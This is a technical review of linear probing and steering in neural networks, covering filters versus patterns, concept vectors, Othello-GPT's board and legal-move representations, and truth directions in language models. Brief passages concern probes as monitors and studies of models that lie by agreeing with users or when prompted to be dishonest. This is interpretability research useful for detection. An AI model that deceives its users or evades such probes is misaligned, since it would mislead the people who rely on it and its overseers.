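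However, the distractor in that simulation was independent of the signal. For a single least-squares probe, the conversion gives Σw, which equals Cov(h, b), so it returns the difference of means, including the ρ·v_l term. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the conversion to magnetic recordings of brain activity and uses only the size of each coefficient, partly because correlations between sources can affect the sign, although they can also affect the size.

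If we have both labels and they are not perfectly correlated, we can recover v_b and v_l exactly. We fit a least-squares probe for each label, then use the covariance matrix of the labels in the conversion instead of that of the probe outputs. This gives the same answer as regressing h on both labels, with the same VIF. Haufe and colleagues state that none of the models they discuss can disentangle correlated components, which is too pessimistic in this case.

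### Reading and steering

The probe's weight vector is better for reading a feature on data like its training data, because it minimises the prediction error. The encoding direction v_b is better for steering, because adding it changes the activation as b would if l stayed fixed. Adding the difference of means changes b by one unit but also changes l by ρ units. In the two-neuron example, adding the probe's weight vector would mostly change the second neuron, which does not change with the class.

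In the Goodfire paper *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) derive related rules for controlling what a network relies on. Suppose a later part of the network computes a weighted sum r·h. Changing b by one unit changes this sum by r·v_b, so b has no effect on the sum exactly when r is perpendicular to the pattern v_b. Making r perpendicular to the filter does not guarantee this.

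The distinction between filter and pattern also matters for erasing a feature. Fel and colleagues show that subtracting a multiple of one fixed vector removes all linearly readable information about the feature only if that vector is parallel to the pattern. If we project out the filter instead, another linear probe can generally recover the feature.

These results assume that the feature varies independently of the others in the data used to estimate its direction. Fel and colleagues point out that a balanced set of contrasting examples can satisfy this assumption even if the two features always occur together in the network's training data. Without such a set, the estimated pattern is v_b + ρ·v_l. Projecting it out removes all linear information about b, but also much of the information about l. If there is no noise and the two directions are perpendicular and equal in length, what remains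 is proportional to l − ρb, which has a correlation of only 0.44 with l when ρ = 0.9.

A probe that is best on average can also read a feature badly when the correlation fails. If the noise is normal in the model with ρ = 0.9 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the least-squares probe for b is right in about 90% of all cases, but in only 58% of those where b and l differ. Projecting onto v_b gives 84% accuracy whether or not b and l differ. A monitor that must work in unusual cases may therefore need a probe that is less accurate on average.

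### Concept vectors in image models

Researchers who study image classifiers call a feature direction a concept activation vector and usually obtain it from the weights of a linear classifier. TCAV, a test that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how often a small step along this vector would raise the score of a given class. If the vector misrepresents the concept, researchers may wrongly conclude from the test that the class score depends on the concept.

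Pahde and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier of two-dimensional points. Its weights are (1, −1) and the concept's direction is (1, 1), so the concept has no effect on the output. But when the concept vector came from a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two groups, the measured sensitivity was positive or negative depending on the angle of the noise. The difference of means, which they call a pattern-based vector, correctly gave zero sensitivity.

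They also compared how well classifier-based and pattern-based vectors help remove a shortcut from a network. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a set of skin photographs, then fine-tuned the trained network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp vector. Before this fine-tuning, an attribution method assigned 62% of the image's relevance to the timestamp. Vectors from four kinds of linear classifier reduced this to between 54% and 60%, and the pattern-based vector reduced it to 26%.

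This is good evidence that the pattern handles noise better than the filter. But Pahde and colleagues assume that noise is independent of the concept's label, both in their two-dimensional demonstration and in their proof that noise leaves the pattern unchanged on average. They leave disentangling correlated concepts to future research.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, study this case directly. They call a vector for one concept entangled with a second concept if every activation with the second concept has a larger projection onto the vector than every activation without it. In symbols, the vector v₁ for concept 1 is entangled with concept 2 if

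h⁺·v₁ > h⁻·v₁

for every activation h⁺ with concept 2 and every h⁻ without it. This is a strict condition, since a single exception breaks it. A vector can include a good deal of another concept without meeting it, and in their experiments they look mainly at cosines.

The experiments used networks trained on three versions of a dataset of generated images showing coloured, textured shapes. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also have other colours. In the third, every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red. The cosine between the "red" and "triangle" vectors showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as the cosine between repeated estimates of the same concept.

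The rise in the cosine is consistent with the two-feature model, but it does not show whether the mixing occurred in the networks' representations or in the estimation of the vectors, because both the networks and the images used to fit the vectors changed between versions. Training on the third version does not require a network to represent "red" and "triangle" separately, so its vectors might coincide even without any estimation error. Fitting vectors for the second network on images with all combinations of colour and shape would help separate these explanations.

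In the second version, TCAV also indicated that "red" raised the score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably does not use redness. However, only triangles were red in its training data, so redness was useful evidence of a triangle and might still have contributed to the score, even though the network did not need it to classify these images correctly.

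They also found negative cosines between concepts that exclude each other, such as "red" and "blue", and suggest that the network encodes them in opposing directions. But the labels alone can produce negative cosines. Suppose each image shows one object in one of three equally common colours, and the network represents the colours as perpendicular vectors of equal length. The difference of means for "red" is then the red vector minus half of each of the other two, and any two of the three estimates have a cosine of −0.5. With equal, independent noise in every coordinate, least-squares probes give the same cosine.

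Concept vectors also depend on the choice of negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors for medical concepts in a melanoma classifier, using images without the relevant structure as negatives. The vector for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with the vector for "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative cosines with all the others. They suggest that the two opposites had a positive cosine because they shared a negative set. Both vectors were also fitted to separate images with vascular structures from images with none, which would give them a shared component. With random images as negatives, the pattern disappeared, but the classifiers for these concepts were only 50–65% accurate. They concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts.

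### Many weight vectors, the same predictions

Collinear neurons make probe weights ambiguous even when the features are uncorrelated. The formula w = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, b) requires Σ to be invertible. If the activations occupy fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons, some nonzero vector z satisfies Σz = 0. The projection z·h is then the same for every input, so w and w + z give identical predictions once we adjust the probe's intercept.

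Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the third neuron's activation always equals the sum of the first two. A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) outputs the first neuron's activation. A probe with weights (0, −1, 1) subtracts the second neuron's activation from the third's, so its output matches the first probe's on every input. The two weight vectors are perpendicular, so a cosine of zero between two probes does not show that they read different features.

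A probe's weights can be unidentified because the sample is small. With 300 activations from a layer of 512 neurons, the data vary in at most 299 dimensions, and more data may fix the problem. But if the network only produces activations in a smaller subspace, the weights are unidentified even with unlimited data. A weight penalty selects one of the equivalent weight vectors.

The pattern does not have this ambiguity, because Σ(w + z) = Σw. The difference of means is also unique, though it may still mix correlated features. For reading, any of the equivalent filters works as long as new activations stay in the same subspace. If steering moves the activation out of that subspace, filters that gave the same readout on all the original data may give different ones. In the three-neuron example, adding 1 to the third neuron alone leaves the first readout unchanged and raises the second by 1.

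### Perfect probes that use other features

If a classifier can separate the classes perfectly, there are usually many weight vectors that do so, even when Σ is invertible. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that training often selects a vector that uses other features too, even when the intended feature alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

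One theorem about max-margin probes applies to fixed activations, centred on zero, whose coordinates divide into two blocks. The first block changes when the concept changes and can separate the concept's labels perfectly on its own. The second contains the features for the network's main task. A max-margin probe maximises the distance from its boundary to the nearest activation. The margin points are the activations nearest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only the concept's block. If the task features can linearly separate the concept's labels among these margin points, the max-margin probe on the full activation gives the task features nonzero weight.

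A probe trained for the widest margin can put weight on a task feature even when the concept feature alone classifies every example correctly. Suppose the first of two coordinates represents the concept and the second represents the task. The positive examples are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative examples are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies every point correctly, with a margin of 1. The second coordinate also separates the two points closest to the boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so giving it some weight can widen the margin. Equal weights on both coordinates give a margin of √2, the largest possible here, so training for the widest margin selects them.

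The general proof also tilts the clean probe towards the task features. Tilting by a small angle θ reduces the contribution of the concept's features in proportion to 1 − cos θ, which is about θ²/2. The task features add an amount proportional to sin θ, which is about θ. For small angles the gain is larger than the loss, so every margin point ends up farther from the decision boundary. The other points started farther away, so a small enough tilt keeps them outside the old margin.

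The theorem's condition depends on where the margin points lie, not on how correlated the labels are. In the example, putting half the data at (3, −1) and (−3, 1) would make the labels uncorrelated but leave the result unchanged. Adding one positive example at (1, −1), however, would make the clean probe optimal again. Correlated labels make the condition more likely to hold, because examples where the features disagree are rare and may not include any margin points. Kumar and colleagues prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient when the concept has only one coordinate.

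The theorem does not give the size of the unwanted weight, and it assumes perfectly separable classes. Under mild conditions it extends to logistic regression, whose weights approach the max-margin direction if training continues indefinitely. For noisy, overlapping classes, the least-squares formula above implies a similar problem and gives its size.

Kumar and colleagues also examine how this affects null-space projection, an erasure method that repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its weight vector. In the two-dimensional example, the first step removes the direction (1, 1). This moves the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the origin, so they lose the task feature along with the concept. In the other two points, the remaining coordinate mixes the concept and the task.

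To test this on language models, they trained task classifiers on data in which the concept took only one value, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". They then applied null-space projection using data in which the task and concept labels were correlated. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried, but not when the labels were uncorrelated. On two sets of Twitter messages, with the author's gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60% when the labels were correlated.

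Stopping the procedure early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task where the labels agreed in 80% of cases, the procedure was stopped when task accuracy began to fall. Changing the concept in the text then changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the projection.

A fall in performance after null-space projection is not enough to show that a network relied on the removed concept, since Kumar and colleagues saw the same fall in classifiers they had trained not to use the concept. Better probes would not entirely solve this problem, because when two features are correlated, any method that removes all linear information about one must also remove some information about the other. Performance can therefore fall even if the network relied only on the second feature.

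## Can board state and legal moves be told apart inside Othello-GPT?

In the two-feature model, either feature could change while the other stayed fixed. In Othello, different boards can have the same legal moves, but the board and the player to move together determine which moves are legal. Ordinary games can therefore show how the activation changes with the board while the legal moves stay fixed. Finding how it changes with the legal moves while the board stays fixed requires either an assumption about how the network combines squares or an experiment that goes beyond ordinary games. Experiments on Othello-GPT give good evidence that it computes legal moves from the contents of squares, but they do not establish how much legality is mixed into a direction such as "A4 is empty" in the last layers.

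### Three squares in a line

The shortest line that makes A4 a legal move has three conditions: A4 is empty, B4 holds an opposing disc, and C4 holds one of the player's own. Suppose each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, and ignore all other lines. A4 is then legal one time in eight. Legality has a variance of 7/64, each condition has a variance of 1/4, and the covariance between legality and each condition is 1/16. Legality therefore has a correlation of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with each condition.

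The conditions are independent, so together they predict 3 × 1/7 = 3/7 of the variance in legality, which gives a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 1.75. A linear regression of the activation on the three conditions and legality therefore loses little precision to collinearity.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem shows which comparison this regression makes. Write ȳ₀, ȳ₂ and ȳ₃ for the average activation when none, two or all three of the conditions hold. The vector that the regression assigns to legality is

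ȳ₃ − 1.5·ȳ₂ + 0.5·ȳ₀

This is zero if each condition adds a fixed vector to the activation. So the regression defines legality's vector as what remains after subtracting the three conditions' separate contributions from the activation when all three hold.

If the network has no vector for legality but has a vector p for the pair "A4 is empty and B4 holds an opposing disc", then ȳ₃ contains p, ȳ₂ contains p/3 on average, and the regression wrongly assigns p/2 to legality. Adding a column for each of the three pairs corrects this error but raises the VIF to 7. If we also add the product of all three conditions, that column is identical to legality and the VIF is infinite. Separating legality from board state therefore depends on which functions of the three conditions we include as board state.

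Li and colleagues note that on a real board, a move is legal if any one of up to eight lines satisfies all its conditions. So A4 can stay legal through one line while another line changes, and some of the experiments below use this.

### Black and white, mine and yours

The first dispute about Othello-GPT's board representation was over whether it was linear, and the answer depended on how the squares were labelled. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "black", "white" or "empty". These probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, compared with 27–29% for a network with random weights. Two-layer nonlinear probes reached an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes were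 enough when they changed the labels to "mine" and "yours".

To see how both results can hold, let m = 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and m = −1 for an opposing disc. Let t = 1 when Black is about to move and t = −1 when White is. A disc is black when m·t = 1 and white when m·t = −1. If the activation contains one vector multiplied by m and another multiplied by t, a linear probe can read m or t but not their product, because no weighted sum of m and t is high for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but low for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A nonlinear probe can compute the product.

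This also explains why the linear colour probes scored about 75–80%. Roughly 53% of squares are empty in the test positions. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time.

Collinearity was not the cause. If the four combinations of m and t are about equally common, m, t and m·t are nearly uncorrelated, with VIFs close to 1. Collinearity would appear if a researcher used only positions with Black to move, because "black" and "mine" would then be the same label. A linear colour probe trained on such data would seem to work almost perfectly there but would get nearly every disc wrong on White's turns.

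As we saw earlier, relabelling "empty" as "empty but not legal" does not change any of the encoding regression's predictions. Replacing ownership with colour does change them, because colour is not a weighted sum of ownership and turn, so we can test which of the two fits the data better. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own networks and found the same contrast, with accuracy in the later layers of about 75% for colour and 99.5% for ownership.

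*MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on several variants of the game at once, and the ownership labels also work in them. These networks could help separate board state from legal moves, because if two variants allow different moves on the same board, legality can change while the board stays fixed.

### The unembedding vectors

Researchers have to estimate the board directions, but they know one direction related to legality exactly. This is u, the unembedding vector for A4, which they can read from the network's weights instead of estimating it from correlated labels. Apart from a final normalisation that rescales the activation x, the score for A4 is u·x.

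However, u is a filter. It determines how the network's output depends on the final activation, but not how the activation moves when A4 becomes legal. Its main use is to measure how much a proposed vector would change the score directly. In the earlier example of 1,000 late positions, the difference of means for "A4 is empty" was a + 0.9b, where a is the encoding direction of emptiness and b that of legality. The direct effect of adding this vector is

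u·a + 0.9·(u·b)

Suppose legality raises A4's score by 9, roughly the gap Nanda found between the log-probabilities of legal and illegal moves. The estimated "empty" vector would then raise the score by 8.1 even if u·a were zero. We would therefore expect a large overlap between an "empty" direction and the unembedding vector whether or not the network itself uses overlapping directions.

The cosines between board directions and unembedding vectors also depend on how the unembedding matrix is centered. Adding the same vector to every column changes the cosines but not the probabilities, because all move scores shift by the same amount. Researchers usually subtract the average column from each one, as the software behind *From States to Dynamics* does by default. Cosines from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

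Nanda and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the activations of earlier layers to see when legal moves become readable. The top move was illegal 21.5% of the time after the first layer, 4.9% after the fifth and 0.1% after the eighth. But an early reading along u could reflect which squares are empty rather than which moves are legal. A probe for emptiness is already 98.9% accurate after the first attention step, and choosing empty squares avoids many illegal moves.

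The same doubt applies to their finding that, from about move 30, the network often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. The result held when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible. They suggest that the network uses simpler circuits late in the game, perhaps combining emptiness with a few other features. This is plausible because an empty square becomes more likely to be legal as the game goes on. But emptiness alone gives the correct set only when every empty square is legal. To find out whether these early readings reflect more than emptiness, we would have to test late positions in which some empty squares are illegal.

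### A smaller board

A replication on a 6×6 board found a close relation between the two kinds of direction. It used a transformer with eight layers and 256-dimensional activations, trained on 2 million random games. The model's top move was illegal 0.03% of the time. With layers numbered 0 to 7, probes recognised empty squares almost perfectly after the attention step in layer 0. Ownership probes reached 99.1% accuracy midway through layer 5. Accuracy over all three labels peaked above 98% around layers 5 and 6, then declined.

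The unembedding vector for A1 had a high cosine similarity with the probe directions for "A1 is empty", "B2 is theirs" and "C3 is mine", the conditions for the shortest diagonal line that makes A1 a legal move. Such overlaps could let a neuron change the board readings for squares it doesn't respond to. For example, one neuron responds when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opposing disc and F4 holds one of the player's own, and it adds the unembedding vector for F2 to the activation. That vector also overlaps with the directions for "E3 is theirs" and "D4 is mine", which belong to a different line through F2, so the neuron shifts the readings for E3 and D4 as well.

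The author concluded that board accuracy declines because the board and unembedding vectors share directions. But a separate probe was fitted at each layer, and shared directions alone should not hurt such a probe. If the board vectors and unembedding vectors are linearly independent, a new probe can still read the board by using a direction perpendicular to every unembedding vector. The author counted 163 known feature vectors in a 256-dimensional space, so they could all be linearly independent.

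A perpendicular readout loses part of the signal, though. If a board vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the only interfering vector, 80% of its length remains in the perpendicular direction. At a cosine of 0.9, only 44% remains. Sharing could therefore explain the decline if the overlaps are large and the activations are noisy.

To measure how much of each component's output lay in the space spanned by a set of probe vectors, the author computed perpendicular axes for that space. The calculation became numerically unstable when the probes were highly collinear, so the author added tiny random perturbations to them. This lets the computation run, but if two vectors are practically identical, the perturbation also determines the second axis, which is another case of the "fictitious determinateness" Frisch warned about.

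### Three explanations

Two other explanations compete with shared directions. The probes may be contaminated, meaning that they include legality because it correlates with the board labels in the data. Or the network may stop maintaining the board once it has worked out the legal moves, a possibility that the author of the replication also raised. Three experiments would give different results under each explanation:

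| Explanation | Probe fitted early and applied late | Positions with the same legal moves | Board edit in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | Makes errors that depend on the legal moves, and refitting restores most of the accuracy | Errors largely disappear, but the overlap with unembedding vectors remains | Changes move scores directly |
| Contaminated probes | Stays accurate and overlaps less with unembedding vectors than a late probe does | A late probe loses accuracy, and refitting reduces its overlap | Changes move scores only through the legality in the vector |
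| Abandoned board | Fails, and refitting does not help | Accuracy is low for squares that do not affect the legal moves | Has no effect |

Contamination can explain the high cosines but not the decline in accuracy. A probe puts weight on legality only when this improves its predictions on its training data, so access to legality should not make a well-fitted probe less accurate on similar data.

There is little evidence that the larger network discards the board state in its last three layers, where *From States to Dynamics* reports linear probe accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43%. Li and colleagues' nonlinear colour probes did get worse at the end of the network, with errors rising from 1.7% to 4.6%. This is possibly because colour depends on both ownership and whose turn it is, and the network may need turn information less once it has computed ownership.

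Hazineh and colleagues tested edits one layer at a time. They took two possible moves, A and B, from the same position and edited the activation after move B so that the probe would decode the board produced by move A. Edits in the middle layers made the move scores resemble those that follow move A. Edits in the last two layers did not, although the probes were near their peak accuracy there. The network apparently still encoded the board in those layers but no longer used it. If the board vectors had overlapped strongly with the unembedding vectors, for either of the first two reasons, the last-layer edits should have changed the scores directly. But the test measures resemblance to a target set of scores, so it could miss smaller or misplaced changes.

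They found a similar gap between what probes can read and what the network uses in single-layer networks. Probes could read the board about as well as in the first layer of the full network, but editing the board representation did not change the predictions as expected.

Nanda and colleagues also found that probes at different layers have similar directions, which is evidence against a large tilt towards legality in the late layers. But they averaged over all squares and all three labels, which could hide a tilt in the "empty" directions alone. Applying early probes to later layers, separately for each label, would be a more sensitive test.

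### Editing the board

Editing activations in the middle of the network addresses contamination more directly. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time by adjusting the activation until their nonlinear probe's output matched the square's new contents. They repeated the change at every later layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 boards reachable through legal play and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 unreachable boards.

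The unreachable boards rule out the explanation that the network just looks up moves it has seen in similar positions. They also break correlations between squares, such as the one between an occupied corner and its neighbours. If editing a corner had also changed its neighbours, many predictions should have been wrong for the edited board. Penalising changes to the other squares during the edit, which Li and colleagues tried, did not clearly help. This suggests that unwanted changes were not a serious problem.

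Their adjustment depends on the current activation, so it could in principle insert the right legal moves for each position rather than just change the square. Nanda and colleagues largely ruled this out by adding a probe's vector for the chosen square and label at each layer, multiplied by a scaling factor. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner. Apart from normalisation, adding a given vector in the last layer changes each move's score by the same amount in every position. But flipping a disc at B4 makes different moves legal depending on the rest of the board, so later layers must have combined the edited square with the others to predict the legal moves correctly.

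The same experiment suggests that the "empty" vector does not contain a large amount of legality. When Nanda and colleagues emptied an occupied square by adding this vector, the average number of errors in the predicted moves was 0.02, compared with 2.73 without the edit. An empty square is a legal move only if playing there captures discs along at least one line. If the vector contained a large amount of legality, adding it would often have made the model predict a move to the emptied square when that move was illegal.

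This limits the contamination but does not rule it out. The error count reflects only changes in which moves rank highest, and the gap between legal and illegal moves is about 9 in log-probability. An "empty" vector could therefore raise an illegal move's score by several units without causing an error. Measuring the emptied square's score in positions where playing there remains illegal would detect smaller amounts of contamination.

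The vector for "flipped", meaning that the last move turned a disc over, is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues subtracted it to make the network treat the disc as not flipped, which reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. But a disc that has just been flipped always belongs to the opponent, so only three of the four combinations of "flipped" and "yours" can occur, as with "legal" and "empty". The edit may work partly because the "flipped" vector contains some of the "yours" vector.

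### Moves matched on the same position

*From States to Dynamics* compares pairs of legal moves from the same position, where one move flips the disc on a chosen square and the other leaves it unchanged. The earlier moves, the move number and the player are identical within each pair. Across 1,000 pairs, the probe's ownership reading for the square differed by 13.98 on its log-odds scale. The reading clearly follows the square rather than the stage of the game, though the two resulting boards can have different legal moves.

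The study also examined the legality of the move just played, which can vary while the preceding board stays fixed. It replaced a move in a real game with an illegal one and kept all the earlier moves. Some replacements were on occupied squares, and others were on empty squares where the player captured nothing. Legality therefore varies among moves to empty squares, and emptiness varies among illegal moves. These comparisons supply combinations that the coming move's label lacks.

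A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy on balanced data. Another separated legal moves from three kinds of illegal move, including those legal only for the opponent, with 77.6% accuracy. So the network carries linear information about legality beyond whether the square is empty. It is uncertain how much, because replacing a legal move with an illegal one also changes which square the player chose, and some squares are legal more often than others at a given stage. A baseline given only the square and the move number would show how much of the accuracy this explains.

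The vectors for the three kinds of illegal move had negative cosines with each other. *From States to Dynamics* explains this by noting that a move can break only one kind of rule. Part of the effect comes from the calculation, which subtracts the average of the four classes' weight vectors from each of them. Any four vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/3.

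### Boards that share the same legal moves

If a network's representation consisted mainly of legal moves, it should treat boards with the same legal moves as similar. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by fine-tuning a trained network on new tasks. For each task, they assigned every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 examples. They repeated this 100 times with new labels and measured how often the network's predictions matched for different boards in unseen examples. If the network generalised from the board itself, its predictions for different boards should be unrelated.

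Vafa and colleagues measured how well their transformer distinguished boards, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). It scored 0.625 for boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves. Four other kinds of network had a gap in the same direction. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still had the right legal moves.

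They conclude that the networks group boards by their legal moves. The grouping is incomplete, since a network that represented only legal moves would score close to 0 rather than 0.458. The gap may also have another source. The test used ten-move openings that were reorderings of one another, and boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike in other ways, such as differing on fewer squares. Comparing pairs that differ on the same number of squares would remove this confound.

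The result is compatible with linear probes recovering the board almost perfectly. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 training examples to converge, enough to find directions along which the activation varies only slightly. Fine-tuning on 100 examples is more likely to pick up whatever varies most. With more data, Vafa and colleagues' transformer also learned tasks that depend on the board rather than on which moves are legal. It predicted which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same architecture without pretraining on Othello.

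Comparing networks does not resolve the ambiguity between board state and legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned highly similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a board representation than earlier work provided. But training a network to predict legal moves also encourages it to represent legality, so similarity between networks does not show which of the two features they share.

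### Neurons that detect lines

Individual neurons show in more detail how the model turns the board into a set of legal moves. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs it turned over. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The trees also did better than sparse linear regressions on the same labels, as we would expect if many neurons respond to combinations of squares.

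Singh and colleagues then chose two lines that could each make the same square legal. They switched off the neurons that responded to the first line and measured the effect in positions where only one of the lines was present. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, the square's score fell by an average of 1.85 when the first line was present and 0.68 when the second was. The effects should have been about equal if the neurons represented only whether the square was legal. The neurons evidently carry information about particular lines, although the smaller effect suggests that some of their output is common to both lines.

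Singh and colleagues also tested whether the board representation is unique. They removed the two directions that a probe used for a square, then trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they describe as chance. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time on ordinary positions, so 33% is chance only if the three labels were equally common in the test.

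If the new probe could learn nothing, the two directions contained all the linear information about the square, along with any legality information mixed into the differences of means. The test therefore cannot show that the board directions are free of legality information. A better test would check whether a probe could still read that square's legality from the remaining activation. If it could, at least part of legality would have its own direction.

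More data cannot separate the two descriptions for neurons that detect lines. If a neuron responds exactly when A4 is empty, B4 holds an opposing disc and C4 holds one of the player's own, it represents both a combination of squares and the legality of A4 along that line. These are two names for the same label, like the product column in the three-square example.

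## Which claims about internal features rested on a confounded direction?

The rules of Othello exclude some combinations of features, such as a legal move to an occupied square. In research on language models, combinations are more often missing because of how researchers chose their examples, so later researchers can add them, and have done so for directions said to mark truth, refusal, awareness of being tested, and deception. In each case, the original evidence did not separate the named feature from something else, but part of the claim survived.

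The errors fall into three groups:

- **Omitted correlated feature.** The data contain every combination of two features, but the researcher estimates one direction and ignores the other feature. The estimate then contains the omitted-variable term derived earlier, and a regression on both labels can remove it.
- **No overlap.** Some combination never occurs, so the same data can't separate the features without further assumptions. The researcher needs new examples.
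- **Wrong choice of variable.** The label or training objective does not match the feature in the claim, as when researchers labelled Othello discs "black" and "white" but the network linearly represented "mine" and "yours". More data with the same label would not help.

### Truth and negation

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark concluded in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that large enough language models linearly represent whether a statement is true. Earlier that year, Levinstein and Herrmann had reported that probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", could fail on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure by proposing that models represent truth in two dimensions, and *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from that result.

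Write τ = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their model of the activation is

h = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P + noise

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction along which negation reverses the positions of true and false statements.

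If every statement is affirmative, p is always 1, so the columns τ and τp are identical and the data determine only the sum t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, true and false ones differ along t_G − t_P. The dot product of t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P is |t_G|² − |t_P|², which is negative if t_P is the longer vector. In that case, a direction estimated from affirmative statements ranks false negated statements above true ones.

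Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones.

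The share of truth-related variance that each direction explained fits this account. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G explained the larger share, and the affirmative probes began to work on negated statements too. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the network's processing, not a general property of how it represents truth.

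They also say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. But a probe trained only on affirmative statements has no variation in polarity to learn from. For the statements about cities, τp equals 1 when the named city and country match and −1 when they do not, whether or not the sentence contains "not". The early probes more likely track this match. A network could compute the match first and combine it with negation later, which would explain why t_G appears in deeper layers.

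This is a case of no overlap, because "true" and "the city and country match" are the same label in affirmative data. Adding negated statements supplies the missing combinations, and the average of the two differences of means then points along t_G. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted such a direction on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities, Spanish–English translations and the negations of both. Its AUROC on 200 held-out statements was between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models. The objection about negation therefore does not rule out a linear truth direction for simple facts.

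### Truth beyond simple facts

It is less clear that one direction covers every kind of truth. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that count cities in a list of two, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Its AUROC on lists of five cities was 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The network may handle the two-city statements by checking each city separately instead of counting. If so, those statements do not separate "the count is right" from "both cities match".

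A probe's direction also depends on the prompt's wording. A probe fitted to simple factual statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" was nearly perpendicular to one fitted to the statements alone, and some probes fitted without the question performed much worse when it was added. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) also reports that truth probes perform worse when superficial features of the input change, even for models that usually answer the underlying questions correctly.

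*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concludes from low cosines and poor transfer that different tasks have separate truth directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), and each probe transferred well to the other four kinds. But the probes largely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because those statements violated the user's expectation.

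The second test partly changes the variable. Its labels are reversed, so a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0. A score near 0.5 means that the probes tracked neither literal truth nor compliance with the user's expectation very well in that setting.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist and that training on one kind of truth does not find them. The result shows that one linear readout can serve every dataset, but not that the network has a single feature for truth, because, as they acknowledge, the probe could be adding up several specific directions. Their interventions on a smaller model also favour the specific directions. Steering along these raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by an average of 0.05, while steering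 along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. However, the test questions were factual, which favours directions fitted to factual data.

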